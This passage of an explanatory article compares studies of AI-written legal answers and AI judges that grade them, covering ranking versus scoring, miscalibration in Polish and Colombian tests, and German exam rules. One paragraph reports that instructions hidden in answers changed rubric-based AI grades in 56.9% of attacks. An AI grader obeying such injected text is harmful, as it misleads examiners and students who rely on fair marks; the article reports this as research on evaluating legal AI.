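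The professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's 75.33% of the time. The AI answers did about as well as those of the best professor. The professors flagged 3.53% of the AI answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers. Scottish Legal News reports that the researchers matched the AI answers to the human ones in length and structure, so style explains less of these results than it otherwise might.

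The professors' preferences were consistent with one another. Salinas and colleagues also found that an AI judge reproduced the professors' agreement well enough to be used to test more models.

The study's task was narrower than advising a client, because a student's question about contract doctrine has no missing facts, no deadline and usually no local procedure. The professors' short answers, written for the study, may not have been their best work. A preference is also only a comparison, so an answer can be preferred to another professor's and still contain an error.

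### Do these findings conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict disappears when the ranking of answers is considered separately from their scores. Nagl points out that an AI judge could correlate perfectly with human graders while giving every answer three points too many. This would not affect a ranking, but it could turn a fail into a pass. LexRubric's judges similarly produced stable ranks but unstable scores. Even in Poland, GPT-4o agreed with the committee that Bielik's judgment was the worst of the three, but it scored that judgment only a few points below the others and gave all three a comfortable pass.

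The Colombian test shows the same pattern, except that the AI judge was too strict. Human experts marked 323 of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge ranked the models almost as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but its scores were about half a point lower on a five-point scale. Manrique and colleagues report that it rated 8.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer, while the experts rated 41.8% useful. Because an AI judge was much too generous in Poland and too strict in Colombia, no fixed correction would make pass rates based on such scores trustworthy.

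Grading also depends on whether judges compare answers or mark them. Nagl describes an experiment in which practising lawyers judged answers written at three levels of quality. When they compared answers in pairs, their rankings closely matched the intended order (a rank correlation of 0.91). When they marked the same kind of answers with rubrics, the match was very weak (0.15). An AI judge also did better with pairs, but reached only 0.38. The professors in the contracts study had the easier job of comparing pairs, while the Polish committee had to decide whether a judgment was good enough.

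Marking instructions that make one AI model a better grader can make another worse. On German law examinations, giving GPT-5 a sample solution and a marking scheme raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law. The same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement. Researchers therefore need to check each new model against human graders, even if its predecessor graded reliably.

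AI judges can also be manipulated. In tests of rubric-based graders, instructions hidden in an answer changed the grade in 56.9% of attacks on average. Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using AI judges to compare models, give students feedback on practice work and assist examiners, but not to replace them.

No study in Nagl's review had tested whether an AI judge gives proper credit to a sound answer that takes a different approach from the reference answer. German examination law forbids examiners to mark such an answer wrong. They must also avoid penalising the same mistake twice, so a student who misreads a dismissal date but calculates the deadline correctly from it should not lose marks again for the deadline.

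Legal advice needs a different rule for the second case. If a chatbot misread the date Ana lost her job, correct arithmetic would not save her claim. A rubric for advice could therefore fail any answer that gives a deadline too late to be safe, however many points it earns elsewhere, just as the Polish committee fails a judgment for one fundamental error.
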